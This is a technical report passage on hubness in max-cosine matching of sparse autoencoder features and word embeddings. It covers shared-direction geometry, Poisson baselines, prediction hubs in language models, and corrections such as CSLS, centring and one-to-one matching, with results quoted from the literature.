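Let *s* be a direction that many features share to some degree, such as the mean direction of a dictionary. We can write any unit vector as a multiple of *s* plus a remainder perpendicular to it. For a query *a* from one dictionary and a candidate *b* from another, this gives

$$a = \alpha s + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,u, \qquad b = \beta s + \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,v$$

where *u* and *v* are unit vectors perpendicular to *s*. Their cosine is

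$$\cos(a,b) = \alpha\beta + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;(u\cdot v)$$

If the remainders are random, $u\cdot v$ averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. The second term therefore shrinks as the dimension grows, while the first stays the same.

Suppose the query has weight α = 0.3 on the shared direction, and two candidates have weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The first candidate scores higher by 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on average, in any number of dimensions. The noise in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $1.28/\sqrt{d-1}$. In 64 dimensions this is 0.16, so the advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations and the second candidate often scores higher. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.02, so the advantage is 3 standard deviations and the first candidate almost always scores higher.

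Searching a whole dictionary magnifies the effect. Imagine 16,384 queries that all have weight 0.3, and 16,384 candidates that all have weight 0.2 except for one with 0.4. The average candidate is the best match of one query. The exceptional one does much better:

| *d* | Advantage over one rival, in standard deviations | Chance of outscoring that rival | Expected best matches, out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
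| 64 | 0.4 | 64% | about 4 |
| 768 | 1.3 | 90% | about 200 |
| 4,096 | 3.0 | 99.9% | about 9,000 |

To come first, a candidate has to outscore every rival, including those that score unusually high by chance. An ordinary candidate rarely does this, but a slightly higher average score makes it much more likely. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of the 16,383 ordinary candidates scores about 0.118 on average, while the exceptional candidate averages 0.12 without needing an unusually high score. Its 9,000 matches reflect no correspondence beyond the shared direction.

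The table holds the weights fixed as dimension grows, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. If the candidates' weights differ only because of random noise around a common mean, the differences shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, as fast as the noise in the scores. An above-average candidate then has about the same advantage in 4,096 dimensions as in 768. So high dimension only amplifies real differences in how strongly features share a direction.

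The advantage is the query's weight times the difference between the candidates' weights. Hubs therefore depend on both dictionaries, so matching *A* to *B* can produce hubs even when matching *B* to *A* doesn't. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for Euclidean distance. In its analysis, queries and candidates come from normal distributions with different variances, and the bias towards central candidates weakens as the candidates' variance falls.

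A small experiment in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) isolates the effect of the shared direction on neighbour counts. For normally distributed data with a mean of zero, the distribution of counts was symmetric after the vectors were scaled to length 1, even in 768 dimensions. For data with a non-zero mean, it stayed skewed after scaling, but subtracting the mean before scaling made it symmetric.

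### How many features have no match by chance

With two dictionaries, the natural count for each feature of *B* is how many features of *A* have it as their max-cosine match. Before calling a feature with a high count a hub, we need to know what counts to expect without hubs.

Around each feature of *B* is a region of the sphere containing all the directions that are closer to it than to any other feature of *B*. If the two dictionaries have the same size *F* and the regions are equally large, a random query falls into any given region with probability 1/*F*. After *F* independent queries, the count for one region is close to a Poisson distribution with mean 1:

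$$P(N=m) = \frac{e^{-1}}{m!}$$

About 37% of *B*'s features are then the best match for no feature, 37% for one, 18% for two and 8% for three or more. The skewness of these counts is 1, not 0. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the highest count is usually 6 or 7, and a count of 10 or more would appear in only about one comparison in 550.

The regions are nearly equal in size for random points in high-dimensional flat space. *On the shape of the typical Poisson-Voronoi cell in high dimensions* (Irlbeck, Kabluchko and Müller, 2025) describes an earlier proof by Alishahi and Sharifitabar that the variance of a region's volume goes to zero as dimension grows. The proof doesn't cover a sphere, but I see no reason why evenly spread directions should behave differently. Radovanović and colleagues also adapt a theorem by Newman and Rinott (1985) that applies within a single set of points. Counts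 again approach a Poisson distribution with mean 1 if a point's closeness to one random point is independent of its closeness to another. If the two are positively correlated, as they are when points have unequal weights on a shared direction, almost all points end up with a count of zero and the variance of the counts becomes infinite.

The baseline changes when the dictionaries differ in size. The mean count is $F_A/F_B$, and the skewness of a Poisson distribution is 1 divided by the square root of its mean. Matching 4,096 features against a dictionary of 16,384 leaves 78% of the larger dictionary without a match and gives a skewness of 2, even without hubs. In the other direction, only about 2% of the smaller dictionary has no match and the skewness is 0.5. Someone who compared the two raw values could easily mistake a difference in size for hubness.

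Real correspondence between features has little effect on the share left unmatched. Suppose a fraction *p* of the features correctly find their true counterparts in *B*, and the remaining queries fall at random over *B*. The share of *B* with no match is then $(1-p)\,e^{-(1-p)}$. If 30% of features are shared, as Paulo and Belrose found for their large Llama dictionary, 35% of *B* is unmatched, compared with 37% if no features are shared. A large number of unmatched features is therefore poor evidence of either hubs or missing features.

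A common mean is easier to detect because it raises the average cosine between the features of two dictionaries. Suppose *A* and *B* each have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, random except for an average weight of 0.3 on a shared direction. The average cosine between a feature of *A* and one of *B* is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, whereas it would be practically zero without the shared direction. About half of the features in *B* have no match, instead of 37%, and a feature at the threshold of the top 1% for weight on the shared direction can expect about six matches. Computing the average cosine takes one line of code, and it would be sensible to report it beside MMCS.

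These effects mostly concern weak matches, because an advantage of 0.06 is too small to overturn the lead that a match at 0.7 has over unrelated candidates. This probably helps explain why *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 97.8%, after replacing max-cosine matching between seeds with one-to-one matching, which prevents a hub from taking several partners. Probe directions are more exposed to these effects because their best cosines are often lower. Eight of Bal's 83 probes had the same nearest feature, whereas under the Poisson baseline, 83 random queries among 16,384 equally likely candidates would produce only about 0.2 pairs with the same nearest feature.

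### Density or dimension?

According to Salvy and colleagues, Low and colleagues argued in 2013 that hubs come from *density gradients* rather than from high dimension. A density gradient is a place where the data become denser in some direction. A point there has more potential neighbours on the denser side, so its nearest neighbour tends to lie on that side, and nearest-neighbour counts are higher in dense regions. Collecting more data doesn't remove the gradient, because it is a property of the distribution.

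Boundaries have the same effect. A point next to the edge of a cube can only have neighbours on the inner side, even if the density inside is uniform. About 6% of the points in a three-dimensional unit cube lie within 0.01 of a face, compared with 87% in 100 dimensions. On this view, the uniform cube in Radovanović and colleagues' experiment produced hubs because it had faces, and adding dimensions put more points near a face.

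A sphere has no boundary, so evenly spread directions are a clean test of both explanations. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that the uniform distribution on a sphere has a mean of zero and no density gradient along the surface. Under either explanation, it should therefore have no hubs in any number of dimensions. In simulations by Salvy and colleagues with 20,000 points in 32 dimensions, normally distributed data had hubs but data distributed uniformly on a sphere had none.

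I think Low and colleagues are right that dimension alone is not enough to produce hubs. But they disagree with Radovanović and colleagues less than it seems, because Radovanović and colleagues also discuss boundaries and explain why "centreless" data have no hubs. Radovanović and colleagues also show why the same kind of unevenness does so little harm in three dimensions, which a density gradient alone doesn't explain. In the shared-direction example, the weights are identical in every row of the table, yet the expected number of matches goes from 4 to 9,000.

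So for a dictionary of unit vectors, a large *d* alone is no reason to expect hubs. Hubs depend on how evenly the directions cover the sphere. Subtracting the mean isn't a complete check, because an uneven distribution can have a mean of zero. Suppose half the queries have weight +0.3 on some direction and half have −0.3, and the candidates are split between +0.2 and −0.2. The mean is zero in both sets. In 768 dimensions, with 16,384 features on each side, a single candidate with weight +0.4 would still be the best match of more than 100 queries, all from the positive half. Crowded clusters of features could have the same effect around many directions at once.

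Data from real networks are uneven enough for this to matter. Salvy and colleagues measured neighbour counts in 17 combinations of a data set and a network that turns images or music into vectors. Without hubs, the top 1% of points should appear in lists of five neighbours slightly more than twice as often as the average point, and fewer than 1% of points should appear in no list. On average across the combinations, the top 1% appeared 8.8 times as often as the average point, and 20% of points appeared in no list. Projecting all the vectors onto a sphere, which makes their lengths equal, lowered these figures to 6.0 and 12%, so differences in length accounted for less than half of the excess in the top 1%. The rest comes from the vectors' directions, and cosine similarity doesn't remove it.

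### Hubs inside language models

*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) looked for hubs in five language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3. The researchers gave each model 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and made three kinds of comparison. The first compared passages with possible next tokens. A model makes this comparison itself when it predicts, by taking the dot product of the passage's final vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and converting the results into probabilities. The researchers treated the most probable tokens as the passage's nearest neighbours. The other two kinds compared passages with passages and tokens with tokens, which a researcher might do but the model doesn't. The study called a passage or token a hub if it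 was among the 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) of at least 100 others.

| Comparison | Skewness of counts | Typical hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Passage with next token, by probability | 41 to 90 | "the", "and", commas, line breaks |
| Passage with passage, by cosine ranking | 3 to 11 | passages on unrelated subjects |
| Token with token, by cosine ranking | 3 to 188 | fragments of code, padding markers, broken characters |

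The middle row leaves out Mistral because the paper lists its skewness as 70.69 on all three collections, and on two of them the counts printed beside that value are too small for the skewness to be that high.

Most of the comparisons with the highest skewness are harmless. In every model, the leading prediction hub was among the ten most probable next tokens for over 10,000 of the 50,000 passages, but many passages really can continue with "the" or a comma. The hubs' counts rose with the tokens' frequency in the text, with a rank correlation of at least 0.63 for every model and collection. The counts also reflected the kind of text. When Pythia was given passages from the Pile, a broad collection of web and technical text, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies from the Pile and only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books.

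Accuracy is even better evidence, since an artefact of geometry should make predictions worse. When Pythia's top prediction on the Pile passages was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% when it wasn't. Hub predictions were more accurate in all 15 combinations of model and collection. Some of this advantage surely comes from frequent tokens being easier to predict, but the advantage is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hubs are noise. Pythia's counts were already strongly skewed at early checkpoints, before the hubs followed token frequency closely, and training then made the hubs useful.

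The token-with-token hubs fail all of these tests. They have little to do with token frequency, and many are strings that rarely occur in ordinary text. In OPT, the largest hub was among the ten nearest neighbours of 17,868 other tokens under cosine ranking. In four of the five models, many hubs remained under cosine ranking, as they would if the vectors' directions were unevenly distributed. The exception was OLMo, which had 182 hubs by Euclidean distance but only two by cosine, so nearly all of its hubs must have depended on the lengths of the vectors.

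The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing than its measurements. Nielsen and colleagues prove that distances based on next-token probabilities don't concentrate as dimension grows, unless the model gives every token nearly the same probability. They take this as a guarantee that any prediction hubs are not nuisance hubs. Their own results show that hubs can form without concentration, since prediction has very many. The Euclidean distances between tokens in OLMo, Mistral and Llama don't clearly concentrate either, yet these models have nuisance hubs, which Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain. Checking for distance concentration is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether hubs are harmful.

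Feature matching can have legitimate hubs too. Suppose dictionary *A* has separate features for Python, Java and C, while the smaller dictionary *B* has one feature for computer code. All three should match it, and one-to-one matching would force two of them into worse matches. We can't tell from a high count alone whether a feature is a legitimate hub like this one or merely has a large weight on a shared direction. Nielsen and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had token frequencies and correct answers, which come from outside the geometry. For features, the activity similarity $r_{ij}$ from the first section can serve the same purpose. The code feature should be active on the same tokens as the three language features, but there is no reason to expect a nuisance hub to be active when its supposed partners are.

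## Translating words between languages: remedies from retrieval research

Researchers comparing two SAEs have no list of correct matches. Researchers who translate words by nearest neighbour run into the same hubs, but they can use a bilingual dictionary to see which matches are wrong. This has let them test a range of corrections. Numbers without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

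### A matching task with an answer key

A *word embedding* gives each word in a language a vector learned from text. *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2017) describes the main training methods. The most popular, skip-gram, trains the vectors to predict which words appear near a given word, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. An English and an Italian embedding have no common axes, like two separately trained language models. But the words are arranged similarly in both spaces, so a linear map can carry one space roughly onto the other.

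To find the map, researchers start from a few thousand known translations. Let the columns of *X* be the vectors of the English words and the columns of *Y* the vectors of their Italian translations. The best map that preserves all lengths and angles has an exact solution:

$$W = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\; \lVert WX - Y\rVert_F = UV^\top, \qquad U\Sigma V^\top = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

The norm is the square root of the summed squared errors, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard matrix factorisation. This way of fitting the map is called the *Procrustes* method. The map can rotate or reflect the English space but can't stretch it, so the cosines between English words stay the same.

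To translate a new English word with vector *x*, we compute *a* = *Wx* and choose the Italian word whose vector *b* has the highest cosine to *a*. This is a max-cosine match. The usual measure of success is precision at 1, the share of test words whose best match is a correct translation. We call this "accuracy" here.

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) reports the standard version of this test. It used 300-dimensional vectors, 200,000 candidate words in the target language and 1,500 test words per language pair. With that many candidates in 300 dimensions, the chance floor is about 0.26. A Procrustes map with plain cosine matching translated 77.4% of the test words correctly from English to Spanish, but only 22.1% from English to Esperanto.

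### How the map itself can create hubs

Early systems learned the map by ordinary regression instead of Procrustes. *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem* (2014) found that this produced strong hubs. The squared distance between a mapped word *a* and a candidate *b* helps to explain why:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 - 2\,a\cdot b + \lVert b\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. Regression pulls mapped words towards the mean, which makes *a* short. This shrinks the middle term, the only one that relates the query to the candidate. The last term, which favours candidates near the mean, does not shrink.

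In *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (2015), Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues mapped the target words into the source space instead of the reverse, so that the regression shrank the candidates and not the queries. They proved that this reduces hubness under a simple model of the data. It also raised accuracy in word translation and image labelling.

A Procrustes map with cosine scores removes this mechanism, but not the hubs that come from unevenly spread directions. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2018) reports that its hubs were mostly the same across runs and similar across language pairs, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one map.

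### Corrections that change the scores

*Centring* subtracts the mean of each set from its vectors before comparing them:

$$s_{\text{cent}}(a,b) = \cos(a-\bar a,\; b-\bar b)$$

In the previous section's artificial example, one candidate had twice the usual weight on a direction that all the features shared, and in 4,096 dimensions it was the nearest match for about 9,000 of 16,384 queries. Centring removes this advantage completely, because the queries no longer have any weight on that direction. Centring has no effect in the two-sided variant, where the mean is already zero.

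*Local scaling* measures each distance relative to how crowded the neighbourhoods of the two points are. Let $\sigma_a$ be the distance from *a* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, and define $\sigma_b$ in the same way. The rescaled distance is

$$\mathrm{LS}(a,b) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(a,b)^2}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b}\right)$$

A hub is close to many points, so its $\sigma_b$ is small and the rescaled distance to it grows. A variant called NICDM divides $d(a,b)$ by $\sqrt{\mu_a\mu_b}$, where each μ is a point's mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours.

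*Mutual proximity* replaces a distance with the probability that both points would find each other unusually close. Let $D_a$ be the distance from *a* to a random other point and $D_b$ the distance from *b* to one:

$$\mathrm{MP}(a,b) = P\bigl(D_a > d(a,b)\ \text{and}\ D_b > d(a,b)\bigr)$$

Within a single data set, we can compute this probability by counting the points that are farther from both members of a pair than the members are from each other. We can't do this count across two dictionaries, because a third feature belongs to one dictionary or the other and so has a cross-dictionary distance to only one member of the pair. A common approximation treats being farther from one member and being farther from the other as independent events and multiplies their probabilities. This approximation works across two dictionaries without changes.

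*Globally corrected retrieval*, the remedy in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, reverses the question. For each candidate *b*, it sorts all the source words by their similarity to *b* and notes the position of the query in that list. The best candidate is the one that ranks the query highest:

$$\hat b(a) = \underset{b}{\arg\min}\;\bigl[\operatorname{rank}_b(a) - \cos(a,b)\bigr]$$

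In practice, the cosine only breaks ties. A hub may be the nearest neighbour of 500 words, but only one of them can come first in the hub's own ranking. The method needs many source words besides the ones to be translated, because a single query would come first in every candidate's ranking.

The *inverted softmax*, from Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, uses probabilities in place of ranks. It estimates how likely the candidate is to translate back to the query:

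$$P(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{\beta\cos(a,b)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\cos(a',b)}}$$

The denominator is a sum over the source words. A hub has high cosines to many of them, so its denominator is large and each of its probabilities is small. The sharpness β needs tuning, which is difficult without known translations.

### CSLS by hand

Conneau and colleagues wanted a correction that treats both languages alike and needs no tuning. Their *cross-domain similarity local scaling*, or CSLS, adapts the idea of local scaling to two sets of vectors:

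$$\mathrm{CSLS}(a,b) = 2\cos(a,b) - r_B(a) - r_A(b)$$

Here $r_B(a)$ is the average cosine between *a* and its *K* nearest neighbours in *B*, and $r_A(b)$ is the average cosine between *b* and its *K* nearest neighbours in *A*. Conneau and colleagues used *K* = 10 and found essentially the same results with 5 and 50.

Suppose that a query has two leading candidates, a hub and the true match:

| Candidate | Cosine to the query | Neighbourhood average | Twice the cosine minus the average |
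|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True match | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Plain cosine ranks the hub first, while CSLS ranks the true match first. The query's own average $r_B(a)$ doesn't appear in the table because it is the same for both candidates. If it were 0.40, the CSLS scores would be 0.12 for the hub and 0.20 for the true match. CSLS reverses the cosine order whenever the difference between the two neighbourhood averages (here 0.18) is more than twice the hub's lead in cosine (here 0.05). NICDM, with 1 minus the cosine as the distance, also ranks the true match first.

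CSLS weakens hubs but doesn't eliminate them. If a candidate's cosine to every query is 0.06 too high, doubling the cosine adds 0.12 to its score and subtracting the neighbourhood average removes only about 0.06, so half of the advantage remains. In the shared-direction example, CSLS would reduce the hub's matches from about 9,000 to about 500 in 4,096 dimensions, and from about 200 to about 20 in 768. Centring does better in that example, but CSLS also works in the two-sided variant because it uses only each candidate's nearest queries.

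### Restricting who can match whom

Another approach keeps the cosines and limits the matches. *Mutual nearest neighbours* accepts a pair only if each member is the other's best match:

$$b = \underset{b'}{\arg\max}\,\cos(a,b') \quad\text{and}\quad a = \underset{a'}{\arg\max}\,\cos(a',b)$$

In the toy example of the first section, this rule keeps $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_3$ with $b_2$, and leaves $a_1$ and $b_3$ unmatched. Each hub can have at most one partner. Conneau and colleagues applied the rule to CSLS scores when they needed reliable word pairs for refining a map, which made their list of pairs much shorter but more accurate.

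Being mutual is weaker evidence of a real match than it sounds, because many pairs are mutual by chance. Two dictionaries of *F* random, evenly spread directions have *F*² possible pairs, and a pair is mutual if its cosine is the highest in both its row and its column of the similarity table. The row and column together contain 2*F* − 1 cosines, each equally likely to be the highest, so each pair has a 1/(2*F* − 1) chance of being mutual. The expected number of mutual pairs is therefore *F*²/(2*F* − 1). For 16,384 features, that is about 8,200 pairs, or half of each dictionary, even though no features really correspond.

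One-to-one matching, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly, maximises the total similarity over all orderings π of two equally large sets:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_i \cos\bigl(a_i,\, b_{\pi(i)}\bigr)$$

*Optimal transport* relaxes the problem by letting a feature divide its weight among several partners:

$$\max_{T \ge 0}\; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\cos(a_i,b_j), \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{F_A}, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{F_B}$$

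The two constraints give every feature in a dictionary the same total weight, so no candidate can receive more than its share. A popular fast approximation starts from the table of $e^{\beta\cos(a_i,b_j)}$ and alternately rescales its rows and columns until the row and column sums satisfy the constraints. The inverted softmax rescales the columns once, so it can be seen as the first step of this procedure.

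When the dictionaries are the same size, the one-to-one restriction makes both methods match every feature, including features that have no counterpart. A later section discusses one-to-one matching as a standard way to compare SAEs trained from different seeds.

### What each remedy costs

The remedies also differ in what a researcher has to compute. In the table, *n* is the number of vectors in each set:

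| Remedy | Main requirement | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Mean of each set | *n* |
| Local scaling and CSLS | Nearest neighbours in both directions | *n*² |
| Mutual proximity | All distances | *n*³, or *n*² with a normal approximation |
| Globally corrected retrieval | Many extra source words, sorted for each candidate | *n*² log *n* |
| Inverted softmax | Many source words and a tuned β | *n*² |
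| Mutual nearest neighbours | Best match in both directions | *n*² |
| Hungarian algorithm | All similarities | *n*³ |

For two dictionaries of 16,384 features, the full table of cosines takes about one gigabyte, so every remedy takes little compute except those whose running time grows with the cube of *n*. For 200,000 words, the table would take 160 gigabytes. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) provides software for local scaling and mutual proximity, including approximate versions whose running time grows only in proportion to *n*.

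The amount of computation becomes an obstacle when the similarity isn't a simple cosine. *How Lexical is Bilingual Lexicon Induction?* (2024) treats using CSLS with a stronger model that reads both words of a pair together as preferable but impractical, because every neighbour search would mean running that model on a huge number of pairs. It uses simple features of the words instead.

It makes sense to look for hubs before correcting for them. *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*, by Dong, Zeng and colleagues, describes a way to do this without computing every neighbour list. The method finds the nearest neighbours of a small random sample, keeps the points that appear most often, and then counts how many of the other points have each of these as a near neighbour. On one set of 51,116 points, it found the ten largest hubs in 0.25 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the full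 count. Data with weaker hubs needed larger samples.

### How much accuracy the remedies recover

Conneau and colleagues compared three scores with the same Procrustes map, so differences within a row of this table come from the score alone:

| Accuracy (%) | Plain cosine | Inverted softmax | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| English to German | 68.4 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
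| English to Russian | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.7 |
| English to Chinese | 40.6 | 35.7 | 42.7 |
| Chinese to English | 30.2 | 37.5 | 36.7 |
| English to Esperanto | 22.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Esperanto to English | 20.4 | 27.9 | 25.3 |

CSLS beat plain cosine in all 12 translation directions, by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. The sampling error on each figure is about one point, so a few of the individual gains are uncertain, but gains in all 12 directions are hard to explain by luck. The paper calls CSLS almost systematically better than the inverted softmax, which is somewhat generous, since CSLS was ahead in eight directions, tied in one and behind in three. Still, unlike CSLS, the inverted softmax did worse than plain cosine from English to Chinese.

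The gains were larger for sentences. Conneau and colleagues represented each sentence by a weighted average of its word vectors and looked for its translation among 200,000 others. CSLS raised accuracy from 53.5% to 69.5% from Italian to English, and from 42.6% to 66.1% from English to Italian. Averages of many word vectors probably resemble one another more than single word vectors do, which would make hubs more likely to form.

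The older remedies are harder to judge because the systems also used different maps. On an earlier English–Italian test, the original regression method translated 33.8% of words correctly from English to Italian, and globally corrected retrieval raised this to 38.5%. From Italian to English, the correction brought no improvement, scoring 24.6% against 24.9% for the original method. Smith and colleagues report a rise from 34% to 43% with the inverted softmax, but they also argued for an orthogonal map, so the softmax may not account for the whole rise.

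The same problem affects the evidence for one-to-one matching. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* built one-to-one matching into the training of the map and scored 38.7% for English to Turkish, up from 28.9% for an earlier system, and 10.5% for English to Hindi, up from 2.1%. Adding a constraint based on word frequency then raised the Hindi score to 31.8%, a much larger gain than one-to-one matching had brought. *Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding* (2019) also improved on CSLS in most tests by taking frequency into account. Rescaling cosines cannot supply this evidence, because word frequency comes from outside the geometry.

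Better training data also improved accuracy more than a better similarity measure did. When Conneau and colleagues replaced their English and Italian embeddings with ones trained on Wikipedia, accuracy with CSLS rose from 44.9% to 63.7%. They attribute most of the increase to the change of text rather than to the newer training method, and suspect that the two Wikipedias use words in more similar ways. A hub correction can't fix a difference in structure between the two spaces.

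*Loss in Translation* (2018) used the retrieval criterion to train the map, instead of applying it only afterwards. This removes a mismatch between training and use, because the map with the lowest squared error isn't necessarily the one that ranks the correct translation first most often.

A result from Conneau and colleagues supports using average match scores such as MMCS. They also trained maps without any known translations and needed a way to choose the best one. They translated the 10,000 most frequent words with CSLS and averaged the cosines of the resulting pairs. During training, this average followed the real accuracy closely, and better than an optimal-transport distance between the two sets did. But they only compared maps between the same two vocabularies, where the chance floor hardly changes. In another pair of spaces, the same average could correspond to a different share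 of correct matches.

### Removing hubs is not the same as finding better neighbours

Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, tested twelve remedies on 50 data sets, including text, images and gene measurements. Here the queries and candidates came from the same set, and the test was whether a point's neighbours could predict its class. Local scaling, NICDM and mutual proximity gave the best overall results. They reduced hubness strongly and improved classification, mostly where hubness was high to begin with. Below a skewness of about 1.4 for *k* = 10, there was little to gain. (Filling neighbour lists at random gives about 0.3.)

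Centring helped with some text collections and did little elsewhere, as one would expect if most data form several clusters with different centres.

The most useful result is that *shared nearest neighbours*, which scores two points by the fraction of their *k* nearest neighbours that they have in common, reduced hubness but made classification worse. Flexer and Schnitzer had already seen this problem on six data sets with strong hubs in *Can Shared Nearest Neighbors Reduce Hubness in High-Dimensional Spaces?*. The method lowered hubness on all six but improved accuracy on only three, whereas local scaling and mutual proximity improved accuracy on all six. On a collection of Twitter data, local scaling raised accuracy from 26.6% to 51.7%. They point out that shared nearest neighbours uses only ranks and discards the distances.

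A fall in skewness isn't evidence that the matches have improved, because assigning every query a random candidate would also remove the hubs. In Feldbauer and Flexer's comparison, classification tended to improve more with methods that made neighbour relations more mutual (rank correlation 0.72), but it was almost unrelated to how well a method removed the advantage of central points (−0.05). These correlations are rough because they cover only twelve methods and two baselines, but they suggest that researchers who correct SAE matches should report an outside check, such as shared activity, alongside the new neighbour counts.

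CSLS also helps less when researchers use it to summarise how well two spaces agree. For *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) ran 816 experiments in which they trained a model on a task in one African language and tested it in another, then compared how well different similarity measures predicted the results. The average CSLS of translated sentence pairs had a mean rank correlation of 0.40 with performance, the same as plain nearest-neighbour accuracy. The uncorrected average cosine had 0.34, and the *cosine gap*, which subtracts the average cosine of all pairs from that of translated pairs, had 0.41. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having some baseline, and a simple one did as well as CSLS.

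Their results are also a reason to be careful when comparing cosine gaps across models. On one task, recognising names, the cosine gap correlated positively with performance within each of the three models (0.37 to 0.60). When the researchers pooled the models, the correlation became negative (−0.18), because the model with the largest gaps performed worst.

### When CSLS makes matches worse

Gong, Wang and Cheung (2023), in *ADELT*, translated computer code between libraries for building neural networks. Their system learns a vector for each keyword, meaning the name of a function or of one of its parameters, and aligns the two libraries' vectors. It then builds a dictionary from the cosines. They tried CSLS with *K* = 5 on two versions of the system and scored the translated code by how many of its function calls were correct (an F1 score, where 100 is perfect):

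| Direction and version | Cosine | CSLS |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch to Keras, small | 80.7 | 83.2 |
| PyTorch to Keras, base | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| Keras to PyTorch, small | 80.9 | 76.6 |
| Keras to PyTorch, base | 82.0 | 76.2 |

CSLS made little difference or helped slightly in one direction, and lowered scores by four to six points in the other. Gong and colleagues explain that hubs weren't a problem because a library has far fewer keywords than a language has words. When there are few valid candidates, penalising those with close neighbours can push correct ones down the ranking.

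CSLS can replace a correct match with a wrong one, as in this invented example. Suppose the correct keyword has a cosine of 0.80 to the query and a neighbourhood average of 0.70, because several related keywords are rightly close to it. A wrong keyword has a cosine of 0.72 and an average of 0.45. Before subtracting the query's own average, the correct keyword scores 0.90 and the wrong one scores 0.99, so CSLS picks the wrong one. A high average over ten neighbours often indicates a hub in a vocabulary of 200,000 words, but in a small vocabulary it may only mean that the keyword is related to several others. An SAE feature in a crowded cluster could lose a correct match in the same way.

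This explanation fits the small version better than the base version. In the small version, the share of common Keras keywords with the correct best match fell from 90.0% to 83.2%. In the base version, it barely changed (from 90.0% to 89.6%), even though the code got worse by the same amount. The rest of the decline in code quality may come from a later step, where ADELT chooses a function by adding its score to those of its parameters. CSLS changes the size of the scores as well as their order, and the sum depends on both. Averaging CSLS scores or comparing them with a threshold could cause similar problems.

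### Words that have no translation

All the remedies except mutual nearest neighbours give every query a partner as long as there are enough candidates. They improve the choice among the candidates, but they don't show that the right answer is one of them. Standard translation tests don't reveal this limitation because they include only words with known translations.

A CSLS score gives some indication of whether a counterpart exists. For random dictionaries of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.14 but a CSLS of only about 0.04, because the neighbourhood averages subtract most of the chance similarity. An isolated match with a cosine of 0.7 would have a CSLS of about 1.04. The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 therefore doesn't carry over to CSLS, but a score near zero suggests that the best candidate doesn't stand out from the other candidates. Scores are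 harder to interpret when a query has no true counterpart but does have a close relative.

Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) tested this case in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*. A *lexical gap* is a word with no single-word equivalent in another language. The researchers took Korean and English emotion adjectives from a hand-made dictionary that marks such gaps. Of the 228 Korean words, 19 were gaps, as were 27 of the 262 English words. The researchers obtained vectors for the words from bilingual language models and computed the CSLS between each word and its nearest neighbour in the other language. If CSLS can detect missing counterparts, gap words should score lower than other words.

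The researchers repeated the test in 4,000 variants for each language, using different models, layers, alignments and random splits of the data. Gap words tended to score lower than other words in 94% of the variants from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean. These percentages measure how consistent the direction of the difference was, but the difference itself could be small. The variants share the same few gap words, so they are far from 4,000 independent confirmations.

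To identify gap words, the researchers trained a classifier on CSLS scores from 20 settings. The settings were ten combinations of model and vector type, each with and without dimensionality reduction, and none used a Procrustes map. Given one gap word and one ordinary word, the classifier rated the gap word as more likely to be a gap 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. At the chosen threshold, it caught 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed the English word "lovesick" and a Korean word with two meanings, only one of which lacks an English word. It also flagged many words that do have translations. Jung and colleagues present it as a way to shorten the list that bilingual experts have to check, which seems the right use for it.

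Even when a word had a correct translation, the methods usually missed it. Without any alignment, CSLS found the translation for about 42% of the test words, and plain cosine for 39% to 40%. A Procrustes map did much worse on new words. It matched over 99% of the word pairs used to fit it, but with CSLS it matched only 18% of new English words and 16% of new Korean ones. The researchers had fewer than 200 pairs for fitting, and the models' vectors have far more dimensions than that, so the map could fit the known pairs almost perfectly without capturing how the languages correspond. If someone aligns two language models with a small set of known feature pairs, the reported similarity of those pairs could be misleadingly high for the same reason.

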